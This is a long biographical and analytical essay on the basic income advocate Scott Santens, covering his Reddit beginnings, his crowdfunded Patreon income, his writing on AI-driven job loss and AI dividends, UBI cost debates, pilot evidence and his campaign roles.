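# Scott Santens: from online writer to basic income advocate and foundation head

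## From a Reddit discussion to full-time advocacy, 2013 to 2015

Scott Santens is an American writer and campaigner who argues that every person should receive a regular cash income with no conditions attached. He has worked on the idea since 2013, and since the end of 2015 supporters have provided him with a monthly income through online pledges. He is also the founder and chief executive of the Income To Support All (ITSA) Foundation, a US charity. Most of what is known about his first years as a campaigner comes from his own essays, speeches and interviews, which are not always consistent.

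He campaigns for universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to every individual with no means test or work requirement. People often use the name more loosely, for example to include guaranteed income, which is also unconditional cash but goes only to a selected or low-income group. Most recent American pilots are guaranteed income programs. A negative income tax pays people with low incomes and shrinks the payment as their earnings rise.

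In *Reddit, Robots, and Resources*, the edited transcript of a podcast from about the spring of 2015, Santens sketched a scheme in which everyone gets $12,000 a year and pays a flat income tax of about 40%. Someone who earns $20,000 would pay $8,000, receive $12,000 and end up $4,000 ahead. Someone who earns $30,000 would break even, and people who earn more would pay in more than they got back. A negative income tax could leave the first two in the same position by sending one $4,000 and the other nothing. The practical difference is that a basic income arrives in full whatever a person earns that month, whereas a negative income tax requires calculating each person's payment from their income. Under either scheme, people keep part of every extra dollar they earn. Santens contrasts this with welfare programmes that withdraw help when a recipient finds a job, which can leave a person no better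 off for working.

Governments and researchers had tried versions of the idea long before Santens heard of it. In the 1970s the United States ran several negative income tax experiments, and Canada ran one in Manitoba, called Mincome, which was open to the whole town of Dauphin. Santens said on the podcast that people worked somewhat fewer hours in these trials because men took longer to choose their next job and new mothers stayed at home longer. Later pilots in Namibia and India paid everyone in a village. Campaigners call this a saturation pilot, because it can show effects on a whole community as well as on the individuals who get the money. In *My Closing Keynote Speech at England's Basic Income North 2023 Conference*, Santens (2023) said that reading about these two pilots was one of the things that "won me over", citing a 42% fall in crime in Namibia and a tripling of entrepreneurship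 in India.

He is a campaigner, and details can change when he retells results. In that speech, his favourite example was a Namibian woman who opened a bakery with her first payment and was soon making a profit of four times her basic income. In an interview with the Halifax Examiner, a Canadian news site, which Rent published as *Universal basic income*, he said the baker with the fourfold earnings was in India.

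### The thread and the robots

Before 2013 Santens made his living as a freelance writer and web developer in New Orleans, where, according to Munk Debates' *Scott Santens*, he has lived since 2009. His portfolio page lists a Bachelor of Science in psychology from the University of Washington in Seattle; in the 2023 speech he gave his academic background as psychology and engineering physics. He was also a regular user of Reddit, a website where people post links and questions and vote posts up or down. The posts with the most votes reach a front page that millions of people read. Reddit has many thousands of forums, called subreddits, each on one subject. Any registered user can open one, and volunteer moderators run it, mostly by setting rules and removing posts that break them.

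In 2013, Reddit's front page featured a discussion about how quickly technology was advancing and how few people realised it. Santens thought he kept up with technology, but the comments shocked him. The example he mentions most is the driverless trucks in Rio Tinto's Australian mines. According to Popular Science's *In Australian Mines, 50-Foot Robot Trucks Take Dangerous Work From Humans* (2013), they had hauled ore in Western Australia since December 2008 and had by then moved 100 million metric tons of material. He was also struck by footage of the small orange robots that carry goods around Amazon's warehouses.

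Santens next read *Manna*, a novel by Marshall Brain, the founder of the website HowStuffWorks. In the novel, a fast-food chain hands the management of its staff to software that breaks work into tiny steps. The software spreads to shops, airports, hospitals and building sites, where people wear headsets and follow its instructions. Machines can do jobs that consist of simple steps, so they then replace the workers. The unemployed end up in welfare dormitories built from a cheap foamed clay. In the other half of the story, a society in Australia gives each person an equal share of what the robots produce. Santens concluded from the book that both futures were possible and that the difference lay in who benefits from the machines.

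Brain made the same argument as a forecast in *Robotic Nation*. He extended Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every 18 to 24 months, and estimated that a $1,000 machine might match the processing power of a human brain around 2040. He also assumed that computer vision would mature by then. He calculated that a $10,000 humanoid robot bought in 2030 would replace three employees working six hours a day and pay for itself in four months, and he predicted that more than half of the American workforce would be unemployed by 2055. Some of his dates were far too early; he thought airlines might do without pilots as soon as 2015. The third part of the series, *Robotic Freedom* (2003), proposed a response, which Brain summarised in *Tell Your Friends about Robotic Freedom* as an equal annual stipend for every citizen. He later campaigned for $25,000 a year.

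Brain had made the full argument from robots to a universal payment ten years before Santens came across his work. Santens told Rent that "no one was really talking automation at all" when he got interested, but that is hard to accept, because Brain and the people in the thread had been talking about it.

Nobody seems to have identified the thread itself. Santens usually places it in the fall or late in 2013, but other details he has given point to the end of that summer. In *Hi Steemit! Scott Santens here*, an introduction he wrote for a blogging site, Santens (2017) recalled that the thread came before the Oxford University study that put 47% of US jobs at risk of automation, which appeared in September 2013. He also recalled joining the basic income subreddit when it had a few hundred subscribers, which was true only between late July and late September. In *Redditors find the future in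 the present*, written for the New Statesman in August 2013, Hern (2013) collected answers from a thread of about the right date and subject, which asked which "mindblowing recent advancements" most people still didn't know about. The answers he picked out concern medical tests, thorium reactors, face scanners and supercapacitors, but not mine trucks or *Manna*, so it may well be a different thread.

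His accounts also differ on what persuaded him. In the earliest, *What I've observed since 2013 in the discussion about a basic income* (2015), someone in the thread recommends *Manna*, and he reads it and then the *Robotic Nation* series and comes away "absolutely convinced". He gave much the same account on the podcast a few weeks later, singling out *Robotic Nation* as what got him thinking about basic income differently. By 2023 his account no longer included Brain. Santens told his English audience that he learned of UBI from the comments and that the existing evidence on cash payments convinced him. Neither Reddit nor *Manna* comes up in the Halifax Examiner interview, which Rent edited for length. In that version, he was fascinated by the history, including the Dauphin trial and President Nixon's Family Assistance Plan, a policy related to basic income that passed the House of Representatives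 twice.

All of this could be true of a few months' reading. But the 2015 versions are much closer to the events, and I think they leave little doubt that an argument about robots won him over first and the trial results then gave him more reasons. The later versions fit his current argument that a basic income would be worth having with or without automation.

### r/BasicIncome

Someone else opened r/BasicIncome on 14 September 2012, about a year before Santens joined. Santens (2014) reported the subreddit's growth for the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), the international association for people who study or support basic income. It had twelve subscribers on 12 April 2013 and reached 100 on 19 July, 1,000 on 23 September, 5,000 on 4 March 2014 and 10,000 on 12 April 2014.

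The forum took 66 days to grow from 100 to 1,000 subscribers and 201 days to grow from 1,000 to 10,000. Santens called this exponential growth, though the growth rate was already slowing. By July 2017 he was reporting just over 40,000 subscribers.

The moderators of Reddit's basic income forum invited Santens to join them in late 2013, when it had fewer than 2,000 subscribers. From then on he read articles about basic income and posted them there nearly every day. It is hard to say how much this contributed to the forum's growth, because outside news also brought people in. Swiss campaigners had collected enough signatures to force a national vote on a basic income, and Santens credited them with starting much of the conversation. In March 2014 Bill Gates warned in a talk that software would soon replace many jobs, and the Reddit discussions that followed brought the forum 745 new subscribers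 in one day, its record at the time. The forum gave Santens daily reading and a ready audience, and in 2017 he wrote that he would not be where he was without Reddit.

### A crowdfunded $1,000 a month

By 2014 he had come to see his paid work as an obstacle, because managing websites and social media accounts for clients took time away from his work on basic income, but he still had rent to pay. On 13 October 2014 he announced on Reddit that he would try to crowdfund a basic income for himself on Patreon (BIEN, 2014). Patreon lets people pledge a small sum, usually every month, to writers, musicians and other creators whose work they like.

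His target was $1,000 a month. Santens explained the figure in *What if you got $1,000 a month, just for being alive?*, an essay for Vox in November 2016: the US poverty line then stood at $11,880 a year, and he wanted a floor directly above it. Progress was slow at first. Five months in, he had 38 patrons and a quarter of the money. He reached the full amount on 11 December 2015 with 143 funders, which works out at about $7 each, and the payments at that level began in January 2016. (The Vox essay has the campaign taking "all of 2014", evidently a slip.)

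In the press release *American Achieves First Crowdfunded Monthly Basic Income*, Santens (2015) described himself as the first person to crowdfund a "perpetual" monthly basic income. BIEN (2015) ran a story in nearly the same words, so it does not independently confirm his claim. The release quotes BIEN's co-chair, the philosopher Karl Widerquist, who made the narrower claim that Santens was the first in the United States.

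Santens attached a rule to his crowdfunded income, which he called the BIG Patreon Creator Pledge (BIG stands for basic income guarantee). He set out the terms in *Dear Patreon*, an open letter to the company from the spring of 2015. A creator who takes the pledge keeps the first $1,111 a month, which leaves about $1,000 after fees, plus $333 for each child. Anything above that goes to other creators who have taken the pledge. The cap covers only Patreon money, so he could still earn any amount elsewhere. He hoped the surplus would pass from one creator to the next until many of them had a basic income. Three creators had signed up by the time of the letter. It is unclear how much money has moved this way since, but in July 2017 he still described himself as the only person in the world living on a crowdfunded basic income by design, which suggests that the pledge had not yet brought anyone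 else a full basic income.

Santens describes most vividly how the way he bargained changed. Before, he would accept $50 for an article that took a week to research and write, because it was better than nothing, and he let publishers reprint his work for free because he was afraid to ask for a fee. Once he could count on $1,000 on the first of each month, he started asking for fees and turned down bad offers. He also felt freer to work unpaid on things he thought important. When a tornado in New Orleans broke his car's rear window, he paid for the repair out of spending money, without putting his housing at risk. His account is plausible and fits what supporters of basic income would predict, but it is one man's testimony about a policy he was already promoting. His articles were also reaching a much larger readership over the same months, which could have let him ask for more money even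 without a basic income.

### How close patronage comes to a basic income

The money resembles a basic income in some ways. It is cash, it comes every month, it goes to an individual, and he doesn't lose any of it when he earns more. Santens argues that patrons "aren't paying creators to work" but freeing them to create. In the Vox essay he stretched the term further to include pensions and trust funds, since they arrive whether or not the recipient works.

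Unlike a pension, Santens's Patreon income depends on whether his patrons still like what he is doing. Tobias Regner of the University of Jena studied Patreon's first 18 months, from 2013 to 2015. According to CultureCase's summary (2025), he found that patrons tend to cancel when they feel a creator has not kept promises. El Sanyoura and Anderson (2022), in *Quantifying the Creator Economy*, analysed every Patreon pledge up to the end of 2020 and found that a pledge was 33.5 percentage points less likely to last twelve months than to last one. With 143 patrons, Santens could lose any one of them without much effect, and he says he has kept his income floor ever since. But he has kept it by continuing to do the work his patrons want done. His published lists of supporters include the venture capitalist Albert Wenger and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, both advocates of basic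 income. His Patreon income looks to me more like a stipend for a campaigner, from people who share his cause, than an income without conditions.

Regner found that the vast majority of early Patreon campaigns attracted no pledges, and that among those that did, only the top 5%, about 1,200 creators, received more than $750 a month. At $1,000 a month, Santens would have been in that group. In *"Rich-Get-Richer"?*, Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2025) used Patreon's earnings data for March of 2018, 2021 and 2024 to compare creators who each used only one social media platform. Median earnings ranged from $46 to $72 a month depending on the platform, even after the researchers excluded everyone who made $10 or less. Averages were three to five times higher because a few people earned so much. Santens used several platforms and so falls outside their sample, but the figures still give a sense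 of how unusual his $1,000 was. In his letter to Patreon, he wrote that the site works like the rest of society, with a few "mega-stars" and many who barely get by, and he meant the Creator Pledge as a partial remedy.

His income also can't show what happens when his neighbours have one too. He later told Rent that there is a big difference between one person in a community getting unconditional cash and everybody getting it. The village baker did well, he said, because the people around her could suddenly afford bread.

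## His writing on automation, AI and basic income, 2014 to 2026

Santens began on Medium, then reached a wider public with guest articles in the Huffington Post, the Boston Globe and Vox. His website archives his work. His newsletter, *Foreword to Civilization*, had that name by 2021 and now runs on Substack. Forward Future, an AI newsletter that Matthew Berman launched, interviewed him in 2025 and has since published guest columns by him. The same text often appears in two or three of these places. When he copied one Substack essay to his website in 2025, he noted that the copy should help people searching for phrases such as "UBI evidence".

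### From driverless trucks to weaker bargaining power

Santens published his forecast about truck drivers, *Self-Driving Trucks Are Going to Hit Us Like a Human-Driven Truck*, on Medium on 14 May 2015, eight days after Nevada licensed a self-driving truck made by Daimler. He started from a map on which truck driver was the most common job in most US states. He counted 3.5 million drivers and 5.2 million other people in the industry, then added the waitresses and motel maids whose jobs depended on drivers' stops, and the small-town businesses that depended on them, for a total of well over 10 million workers. He argued that trucks would go driverless before cars because they only need to drive themselves on highways, which are simpler than city streets, and because freight companies would save on wages. Drawing on a range of published estimates, he predicted that "massive disruption" would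 begin between 2020 and 2030, perhaps as early as 2025, and leave more than 3 million truckers out of work.

The predicted date has held up better than the predicted scale. Aurora, an American company, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in 2025, but far fewer than 3 million truckers have lost their jobs as a result. The assumption about highways was also shaky. Waymo, which grew out of the Google project Santens cited, carried the public on city streets for years before it opened freeway rides to them in late 2025.

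His count also treated every driver as replaceable. A researcher interviewed for Penn Today's *Science fiction or the future of trucking?* expected a couple of hundred thousand jobs to be lost. Most drivers also load, unload, do paperwork or stock shelves, and someone still has to take the trailer from the highway to its destination.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Se-dol by four games to one. In his essay *Deep Learning Is Going to Teach Us All the Lesson* (a different version ran in the Boston Globe), Santens took this as a sign that no kind of work was safe. He divided jobs into routine and nonroutine, and each of those into mental and manual. Routine jobs of both kinds had stopped growing around 1990, he wrote, because a programmer can write rules for work that never changes. Nonroutine jobs had kept the economy going, but machines could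 now learn from examples instead of written rules, so they could take those jobs too. One of his examples was Amelia, a call-centre program that resolved one call in ten in its first week at a company and six in ten by the end of its second month.

This essay has held up better than the one on trucks. According to O'Reilly's *Scenario planning for AI and the jobless future*, the software company Salesforce has shed thousands of customer support workers, saying that AI was already doing half the work. The near-term forecasts he relied on were less accurate. He quoted a World Economic Forum estimate of a net loss of 5 million jobs by 2020, but just before the pandemic US unemployment was at its lowest in fifty years.

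By then he had an answer to that kind of objection. In *It's Time for Technology to Serve All Humankind with Universal Basic Income*, a keynote he wrote for an audience in Sweden in late 2017, Santens told his listeners that the damage had begun in 1990 and that they were looking for it in the wrong place. He argued that machines take middle-skill jobs first. The people who lose them can't afford to stay idle, so they take what work they can find and compete with everyone else at that level. Wages, hours and job security then get worse while the unemployment rate stays low. This account is more realistic than the cliff of 2015, and harder to refute because full employment no longer counts against it.

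Santens began the title of his 2023 essay on the subject with "A.I. Will Not Displace Everyone, Everywhere, All at Once" and used the rest of it to predict a rapid change that would worsen inequality, insecurity and poverty. He reasons that AI makes some workers more productive, so their employer needs fewer of them for the same output, and whether the rest keep their jobs depends on whether customers buy more. If software doubles what ten people can produce, the firm needs only five of them unless it can sell twice as much. He thinks a basic income helps sustain the demand needed to keep the other five employed.

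By December 2025 Santens was putting the likely disruption at 10% to 25% of the labour market. In *Eduardo Porter is Still Wrong About UBI and AI*, he supported this range with estimates that measure different things. The World Economic Forum's 22% by 2030 counts new jobs as well as lost ones, and the same report forecast a net gain of 78 million jobs worldwide. MIT's 11.7% is the share of work, by wage value, that AI could technically do. The highest estimate on his list that is strictly about jobs, 25% by 2028, comes from a study that the Gerald Huff Fund for Humanity published jointly with the National Science Foundation. Santens sits on the fund's board but didn't mention this in the piece.

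His latest version of the argument puts pay first. In *Article published for the Imagining the Digital Future survey of experts report*, Santens (2026) wrote, "Even without outright replacement, the credible threat of replacement weakens bargaining power." An employee who knows that software could do the job is in a weaker position to ask for a raise, so pay and conditions can worsen before anyone loses work.

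The evidence so far doesn't settle this, and some of it suggests the opposite. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. But in the 2025 version of that research, they reported that the adjustment affected employment much more than pay, the reverse of the order Santens describes. O'Reilly also cites a Vanguard study in which the 100 occupations most exposed to AI did better than the rest of the labour market on both job growth and wages. The Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI*, gives Santens more support. It found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Brookings, in *Research on AI and the labor market*, advises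 scepticism about even the most robust of these findings, because exposed occupations also differ in how much employers over-hired for them during the pandemic and how easily people can do them from home.

### The AI dividend

In recent years Santens has increasingly presented basic income as an AI dividend, a payment to everyone from the wealth that AI produces. In his December 2025 reply to Porter, he argues that public money paid for much of the research behind AI, through universities and decades of government grants. Companies then trained their models on the words and pictures of billions of people, living and dead, whom nobody asked or paid. Both the research and the training material drew on knowledge built up by earlier generations, which Santens, borrowing from the political economist Gar Alperovitz, calls "a gift of the past". He reasons that no one alive can claim that gift as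 their own work, so everyone should own a share of what it earns and receive the return by right. The argument appears in brief, as "We all made AI possible", in *The AI Pledge for Humanity*, an Action Network petition he launched in 2026.

The claim about data is the weakest part of Santens's argument. If people deserve money because their writing trained the models, someone who spent ten years editing Wikipedia deserves more than someone who never went online, and a novelist in Lagos has as good a claim as one in Chicago. That would justify unequal payments to people all over the world, but Santens proposes equal payments within one country. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) mentions proposals that start from the same premise but would instead give individuals property rights over training data, so that they could bargain for a price.

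Santens can fall back on the argument that wealth is inherited, which doesn't depend on a record of who contributed what. An equal split is a natural way to divide something that nobody living made, although this also gives no reason to limit the split to one country. But the argument applies to railways and antibiotics as much as to AI, as Santens accepts when he writes that most wealth rests on a collective gift. AI mainly adds urgency and a large new pool of profits to tax.

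His most distinctive idea for funding basic income is a tax paid in shares. Companies with more than $100 million in revenue would issue 1.5% of new stock each year, and the shares would go into a national wealth fund that pays everyone a dividend. Santens estimates that this would raise over $1.4 trillion a year, or about $365 a month per American, and that a 10% value-added tax would add more than $450 a month. He would also tax land.

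### What a basic income costs

The economics journalist Eduardo Porter attacked universal basic income in *Why Universal Basic Income Still Can't Meet the Challenges*, published in The Guardian on 15 December 2025. He asked how a truck driver was supposed to live on $1,000 a month, the sum Andrew Yang had proposed when he ran for president. Two parents with two children would get $24,000 a year from Yang's plan and still be 25% short of the poverty line. Porter argued that if AI does take most jobs, a payment that size would be too small, and one that could replace wages would be very expensive. He put the cost of giving everyone the median income at $14 trillion.

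Santens replied within days that a basic income is a floor and that people would earn wages on top of it. His argument holds if he is right that AI will disrupt at most a quarter of jobs. It is weaker for the 3 million unemployed truckers in his own 2015 essay, who would have no wages to add.

His argument about cost was stronger. If three people earn nothing, $20,000 and $76,000 a year, and each receives $16,000 a year funded by a 50% tax on earnings, the gross cost is $48,000. The first pays no tax, the second pays $10,000 and the third pays $38,000, so the first ends up $16,000 ahead, the second $6,000 ahead and the third $22,000 behind. The net cost is the $22,000 that moves from the third person to the other two.

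Santens cites a working paper by Karl Widerquist and Jack Rossbach on the cost for the United States as a whole. They estimate that paying $16,000 per adult and $8,000 per child would cost a net $605 billion to $649 billion a year, a little over 2% of GDP. Porter's family of four would get $48,000, twice what Yang offered.

Santens is right that critics who quote only the gross cost mislead their readers, but the net cost he cites, 2% of GDP, depends on a high tax rate. Widerquist and Rossbach assume that people pay back 50 cents of basic income for every dollar they earn, so an adult earning $32,000 pays back the full $16,000. Three months before he cited them, Santens had promised in *The Reports of UBI's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated* that an unemployed person who found work under a basic income would face only the 10% rate of the bottom tax bracket. At that rate, someone would have to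 earn $160,000 before paying back $16,000. Most Americans would then receive more than they paid back, and the net cost would be far more than 2% of GDP. Taxes on spending or land could cover some of the difference, but the same people would pay many of those taxes too.

### The trials that found little

Until 2024 the most awkward questions for Santens were about money. Then the results of the largest recent American trial of guaranteed income came out. OpenResearch, which Sam Altman of OpenAI backed, gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 people with low incomes in Illinois and Texas for three years from 2020, and $50 a month to a comparison group of 2,000. People who got the larger sum did about eight fewer days of paid work a year. The health results disappointed supporters more. The Editors' *How "Effective" Is Guaranteed Income?* quotes the paper by Sarah Miller and four colleagues, who found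 no improvement in physical health and could rule out even very small ones. Mental health improved at first, but the difference between the groups had disappeared by the second year.

In a long reply on 13 September 2025, Santens argued that the pandemic, the stimulus payments and then inflation had overwhelmed the effect of the money, and he compared the trials to testing a lifeboat in a typhoon. His best example is Stockton, California, where people who received $500 a month from February 2019 reported better mental health in the first year but lost that gain once Covid arrived.

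OpenResearch chose its two groups at random, and both lived through the same crisis. A crisis can make the cash matter less, but it doesn't by itself favour the comparison group. The timing also doesn't fit a simple Covid explanation, because the gain appeared during the worst of the pandemic and faded as it eased. Inflation, which peaked in 2022, fits better.

His argument about household size was stronger. In Baby's First Years, a trial that found no effect on young children's brain activity, mothers got $333 a month for households with a median of five people. A German trial gave €1,200 a month to people who lived alone, and Santens reports that their mental health improved by a third of a standard deviation, about as much as people gain from therapy.

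The lesson he drew from the village baker applies too, since a thousand recipients scattered across two states can't be one another's customers. Karl Widerquist argues in The MIT Press Reader's *The Fatal Trap UBI Boosters Keep Falling Into* that no experiment can measure how far a basic income would push up wages, because that depends on millions of people. Landry (2024), in *Guaranteed Income Pilots*, also warns against treating a small, short pilot like a drug trial that only needs scaling up. These limits are a good reason not to read either the OpenResearch results or the more encouraging pilots as a verdict on a national programme, and they leave Santens's claims about bargaining power without a direct test.

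Corinth and Mayhew (2026), of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, reviewed the American basic income pilots. According to The Daily Economy's *What 122 Universal Basic Income Experiments Actually Show*, they found 122 pilots, of which 30 were randomised and had published results on employment. Those 30 showed an average rise in employment of 0.8 percentage points. Corinth and Mayhew advise against relying on that number because most of the pilots were small and lost many participants. They also doubt that results from the pandemic years apply to a permanent national programme, a view close to Santens's own.

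He is less strict with results he likes. He questions whether the comparison groups in the disappointing trials were comparable, but relies on the Namibian village pilot, which had no comparison village. He emphasizes the programme in Chelsea, Massachusetts, where recipients of $200 to $400 a month made 27% fewer emergency department visits, though he wonders whether the pandemic exaggerated the effect. City Journal points out that the programme produced no results on its research team's primary outcomes. In September 2025 he wrote that a study had found an overall increase in employment from Alaska's annual dividend, but in a 2026 column he wrote that the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu had found no effect on overall employment and a small rise in part-time work. If he meant the same study, the later description is the accurate one.

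The Halifax Examiner interview gives a 90% fall in hospitalisations in Dauphin during the Mincome trial. In *The Town with No Poverty* (2011), the economist Evelyn Forget, who tracked down the town's health records, put the fall at 8.5% relative to a comparison group, and Santens gave 9% in his September 2025 essay. The error is probably not his fault, as the newspaper edited the interview and "nine" could have become "ninety" at any stage.

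### The automation tax

*The AI Layoff Trap* challenged him in a different way, because its authors share his fear that firms will automate away their own customers' jobs. Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas built a model in which a firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, *s*. The worker then has less to spend, and the industry loses sales worth *ℓ*. If *N* firms share the market equally, the firm that replaced the worker bears only *ℓ*/*N* of that loss, and its rivals bear the rest.

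Each further task is harder to automate, at a rate *k*. So a firm stops when the share of tasks it has automated reaches (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*, although the firms together would earn the most by stopping at (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. With seven firms (*N*), a wage of 1, a saving (*s*) of 0.7, a demand loss (*ℓ*) of 0.35 and *k* set to 1, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, when 35% would be best for all of them. No firm can fix this by holding back, because it would lose the savings and still suffer the demand loss from its rivals' automation.

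A basic income goes to everyone, employed or not, so in the model it adds the same amount to spending however many people a firm lays off. It makes everyone more comfortable but leaves the automated share at 65%. A tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that falls on rivals (0.30 in this example), lowers that share to 35%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that their result is not a judgment on every design of basic income, and call basic income a complement to the tax.

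Santens responded in a guest column for Forward Future, *Economists just proved UBI can't stop AI layoffs*. He praised the paper's account of the trap but objected that it found basic income changed nothing because it had defined basic income as a constant. He argued that a basic income would let laid-off workers retrain, start a business or wait for a better job, and so recover a higher share of their lost wages. A higher share does shrink *ℓ* in the model, but a basic income could raise or lower that share, depending on how people behave. Someone who waits longer for a better job recovers less income in the meantime, and the OpenResearch recipients worked slightly less.

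He touches on a better argument near the end, when he calls for a dividend "that rises as the robots do". Because this payment would grow with automation instead of staying constant, automating a task would restore some of the spending it removes, and *ℓ* would fall without anyone having to retrain.

The deeper disagreement is about what the tax is for. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas want it to slow automation to the level that is best for everyone. Santens wrote in the column that he wants the robots to go as fast as they safely can, with a tax that pays for the dividend. He thinks the harm comes from requiring people to have a job to get an income.

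By September he had moved somewhat closer to the authors' position. In *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax*, Santens (2026) agreed that a tax on automation was the solution, but still rejected their view of basic income. His version would let companies avoid the tax by sharing their gains through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices or a "Displacement Dividend" for the workers they replace. The dividend resembles the severance pay that narrows the gap in the authors' model. Because it would go only to people who have lost their jobs, it is also the kind of targeted help that Santens usually argues against.

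## Movement organisations, political campaigns and a book, 2014 to 2026

Alongside his writing, Santens took posts in most of the American groups that campaign for basic income. His biographies list these posts together, although some involved regular work and others mainly involved lending his name.

The oldest of these groups is the US Basic Income Guarantee Network, BIEN's American affiliate, which brings researchers and campaigners together at conferences. Santens joined as a member and later sat on its board. During the pandemic, Literary Hub's *Is This the Moment When Universal Basic Income Becomes a Reality?* called him the network's "director", probably meaning one of several board members. Basic Income Action and the Universal Income Project were smaller groups that tried to turn interest in basic income into political organising. Santens was involved in both, but it is unclear how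 much he did for either or when he stopped.

Some biographies describe Santens as a founding member of the Economic Security Project, and others as an adviser to it. The project, which started in 2016 with money from the Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes, funds cash pilots and campaigns. "Founding member" most likely means that he was one of the many supporters who put their names to its launch, which would be an endorsement rather than a job.

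By 2021, Santens was the editor of Basic Income Today, a daily news site about basic income. At the end of both 2023 and 2024, he wrote that he read around 100 articles a month as its editor and as a moderator of the Reddit forum. When he introduced his favourite articles of 2025, he called himself a moderator and the host of a video show, but not the editor, so he had apparently given up the job, or at least the title, by then.

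Santens also sits on the board of the Gerald Huff Fund for Humanity, which promotes basic income as an answer to technological unemployment. He has served since the fund began and still listed the post on his website in November 2026. He got the position through his friendship with Huff.

### Gerald Huff and the speaking invitations

Gerald Huff was a principal software engineer at Tesla. According to BookBaby's *About the Author*, he led the technical work on the software that directed Model 3 parts around the factory. He worked on automation but also worried about it. In 2014 he ran a workshop on the future of jobs with 30 experts from technology, labour and government, and he wrote a thriller on the same theme, which was published after his death.

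In *I Just Launched the AI Pledge for Humanity. Here's Why*, Santens says that Huff began speaking publicly about the need for a basic income, and that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, eventually called Huff into his office and told him to stop or be fired. Huff then turned down speaking invitations and passed them to Santens, who says they led to many of the talks that built his career.

Santens knows of the invitations first-hand, but for the threat he cites *Force of Nature* (2022), a memoir by Huff's mother, Gisèle Huff. As he describes the meeting, only Musk and Huff were there, so he and Gisèle Huff would both know of it second-hand. Musk does not seem to have replied publicly. He has backed a similar policy, which Audacy's *Elon Musk says universal high income will solve our issues with AI* describes as federal cheques for everyone, and Santens dates Musk's remarks of this kind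 to 2016. Musk could like the idea and still object to an employee's speeches about it, but Santens does not say what the objection was.

Huff died on 17 November 2018, as his mother records in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Gisele Huff*. She had spent more than two decades running a foundation that invested in changing American schools, and she started the fund to continue his work.

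### Andrew Yang

Santens says in *Andrew Yang Has Begun Paying People to Use Their Phones Less* that he considered Yang a friend before Yang ran for president. Yang, an entrepreneur, filed to run in November 2017. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Meet Andrew Yang, Democratic Presidential Candidate* describes him as a single-issue candidate focused on the future of work. He proposed a "Freedom Dividend" of $1,000 a month for every American adult. LEO Weekly, a Louisville newspaper, reported that he would fund it with a 10% value-added tax and let people on low incomes choose between the dividend and their existing benefits. Someone receiving $700 a month in benefits would therefore gain only $300 a month by switching.

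In his book *The War on Normal People*, according to Munk Debates, Yang named Santens among the people who had influenced his ideas. This is stronger evidence of Santens's influence than most of the praise in his biographies, because it comes from the person he is supposed to have influenced. It doesn't show which ideas came from Santens, though, and by 2018 plenty of other people were citing automation as a reason for basic income.

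During the campaign Santens made the case for Yang in public and advised him on basic income. Basic Income News' *Kentucky Senate Democratic Primary Candidate Mike Broihier Endorses UBI* (2020) calls him a "former Yang campaign surrogate", and the podcast The Political Orphanage (2020) introduced him as someone who had advised Yang on the policy. He also compiled a visual history of what he called the #YangMediaBlackout. The history grew out of a tweet in June 2019, when the news channel MSNBC had left Yang out of its coverage, and it still appears on his author page at Vocal, a self-publishing site. None of these descriptions puts him on the campaign's staff or credits him with designing the Freedom Dividend.

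Yang dropped out early in 2020. According to Wikipedia's *Andrew Yang*, on 5 March he announced Humanity Forward, a non-profit to promote his campaign ideas, including basic income and ranked-choice voting. Munk Debates' undated biography lists Santens as a senior adviser to it. By November 2026 he no longer mentioned the post on his home page, and it is unclear when it ended or how much work it involved. Humanity Forward (2022) announced that Gisèle Huff had joined its advisory board in September 2022.

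### The Broihier plan

Santens had a more definite job in Kentucky, where Mike Broihier took him on as senior policy adviser in February 2020. Broihier, a farmer and retired Marine officer, was one of several Democrats competing to run against Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader in the Senate. Broihier had learned about basic income through his son, who supported Yang. He looked for the arguments on both sides and put his questions to Santens before appointing him.

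Broihier argued to Kentuckians that their state had supplied the country with coal and timber for generations and that they should share in that wealth, as Alaskans do through their annual dividend. Their case had little to do with automation, and Santens told Basic Income News he wanted to show that a basic income "is about far more than robots".

Broihier began with Yang's $1,000 a month. In April, after the pandemic had shut down much of the economy, Broihier added a much larger plan, written by Santens, to the platform. Santens published the full plan in *My Proposal for an Emergency UBI That Transitions Into a Permanent UBI*. Every adult would get $2,000 a month and every child $1,000 until one month after the recession ended. The payments would then fall to a permanent $1,200 and $400, indexed to GDP per capita. A couple with two children would receive $6,000 a month during the emergency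 and $3,200 afterwards.

The Treasury would pay for the emergency phase by minting platinum coins with a face value of $1 trillion each, which the Federal Reserve would have to buy. Congresswoman Rashida Tlaib had also proposed this method in her ABC Act. Santens preferred it to borrowing because a bigger national debt might later give politicians a reason for cuts. The permanent phase would rely on a 10% value-added tax and on abolishing tax breaks, which he valued at more than $1.5 trillion a year. Social Security would continue on top of the basic income. Most means-tested programmes would also survive, but they would count the basic income as income, so fewer people would qualify.

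He set the permanent amounts to keep everyone above the federal poverty line, even if the new tax raised all prices by 10%. The amounts almost achieve this. A single adult would have $14,400 a year against an adjusted line of $14,036, but a single parent with three children would fall about $20 short.

The funding is less secure. The plan gives no total cost, but with roughly 250 million adults and 75 million children, the permanent payments would come to about $4 trillion a year. Santens has since estimated that a 10% value-added tax would raise $1.76 trillion in today's larger economy. Adding the $1.5 trillion in tax breaks still leaves about $700 billion unfunded. The plan also cuts the Social Security tax on wages from 12.4% to 8%, though high earners would pay it on all of their wages. Santens expected savings on welfare and, eventually, on the crime and ill health that poverty causes.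 Those savings might be large, but they would arrive slowly, while the payments would be due every month.

A further dividend would return the revenue from a carbon tax that started at $40 a ton and rose by $15 a year. Another would come from a national fund holding shares that public companies would have to issue, 3% at the start and then 0.5% a year. This share requirement is an early version of the share tax he now proposes at 1.5% a year.

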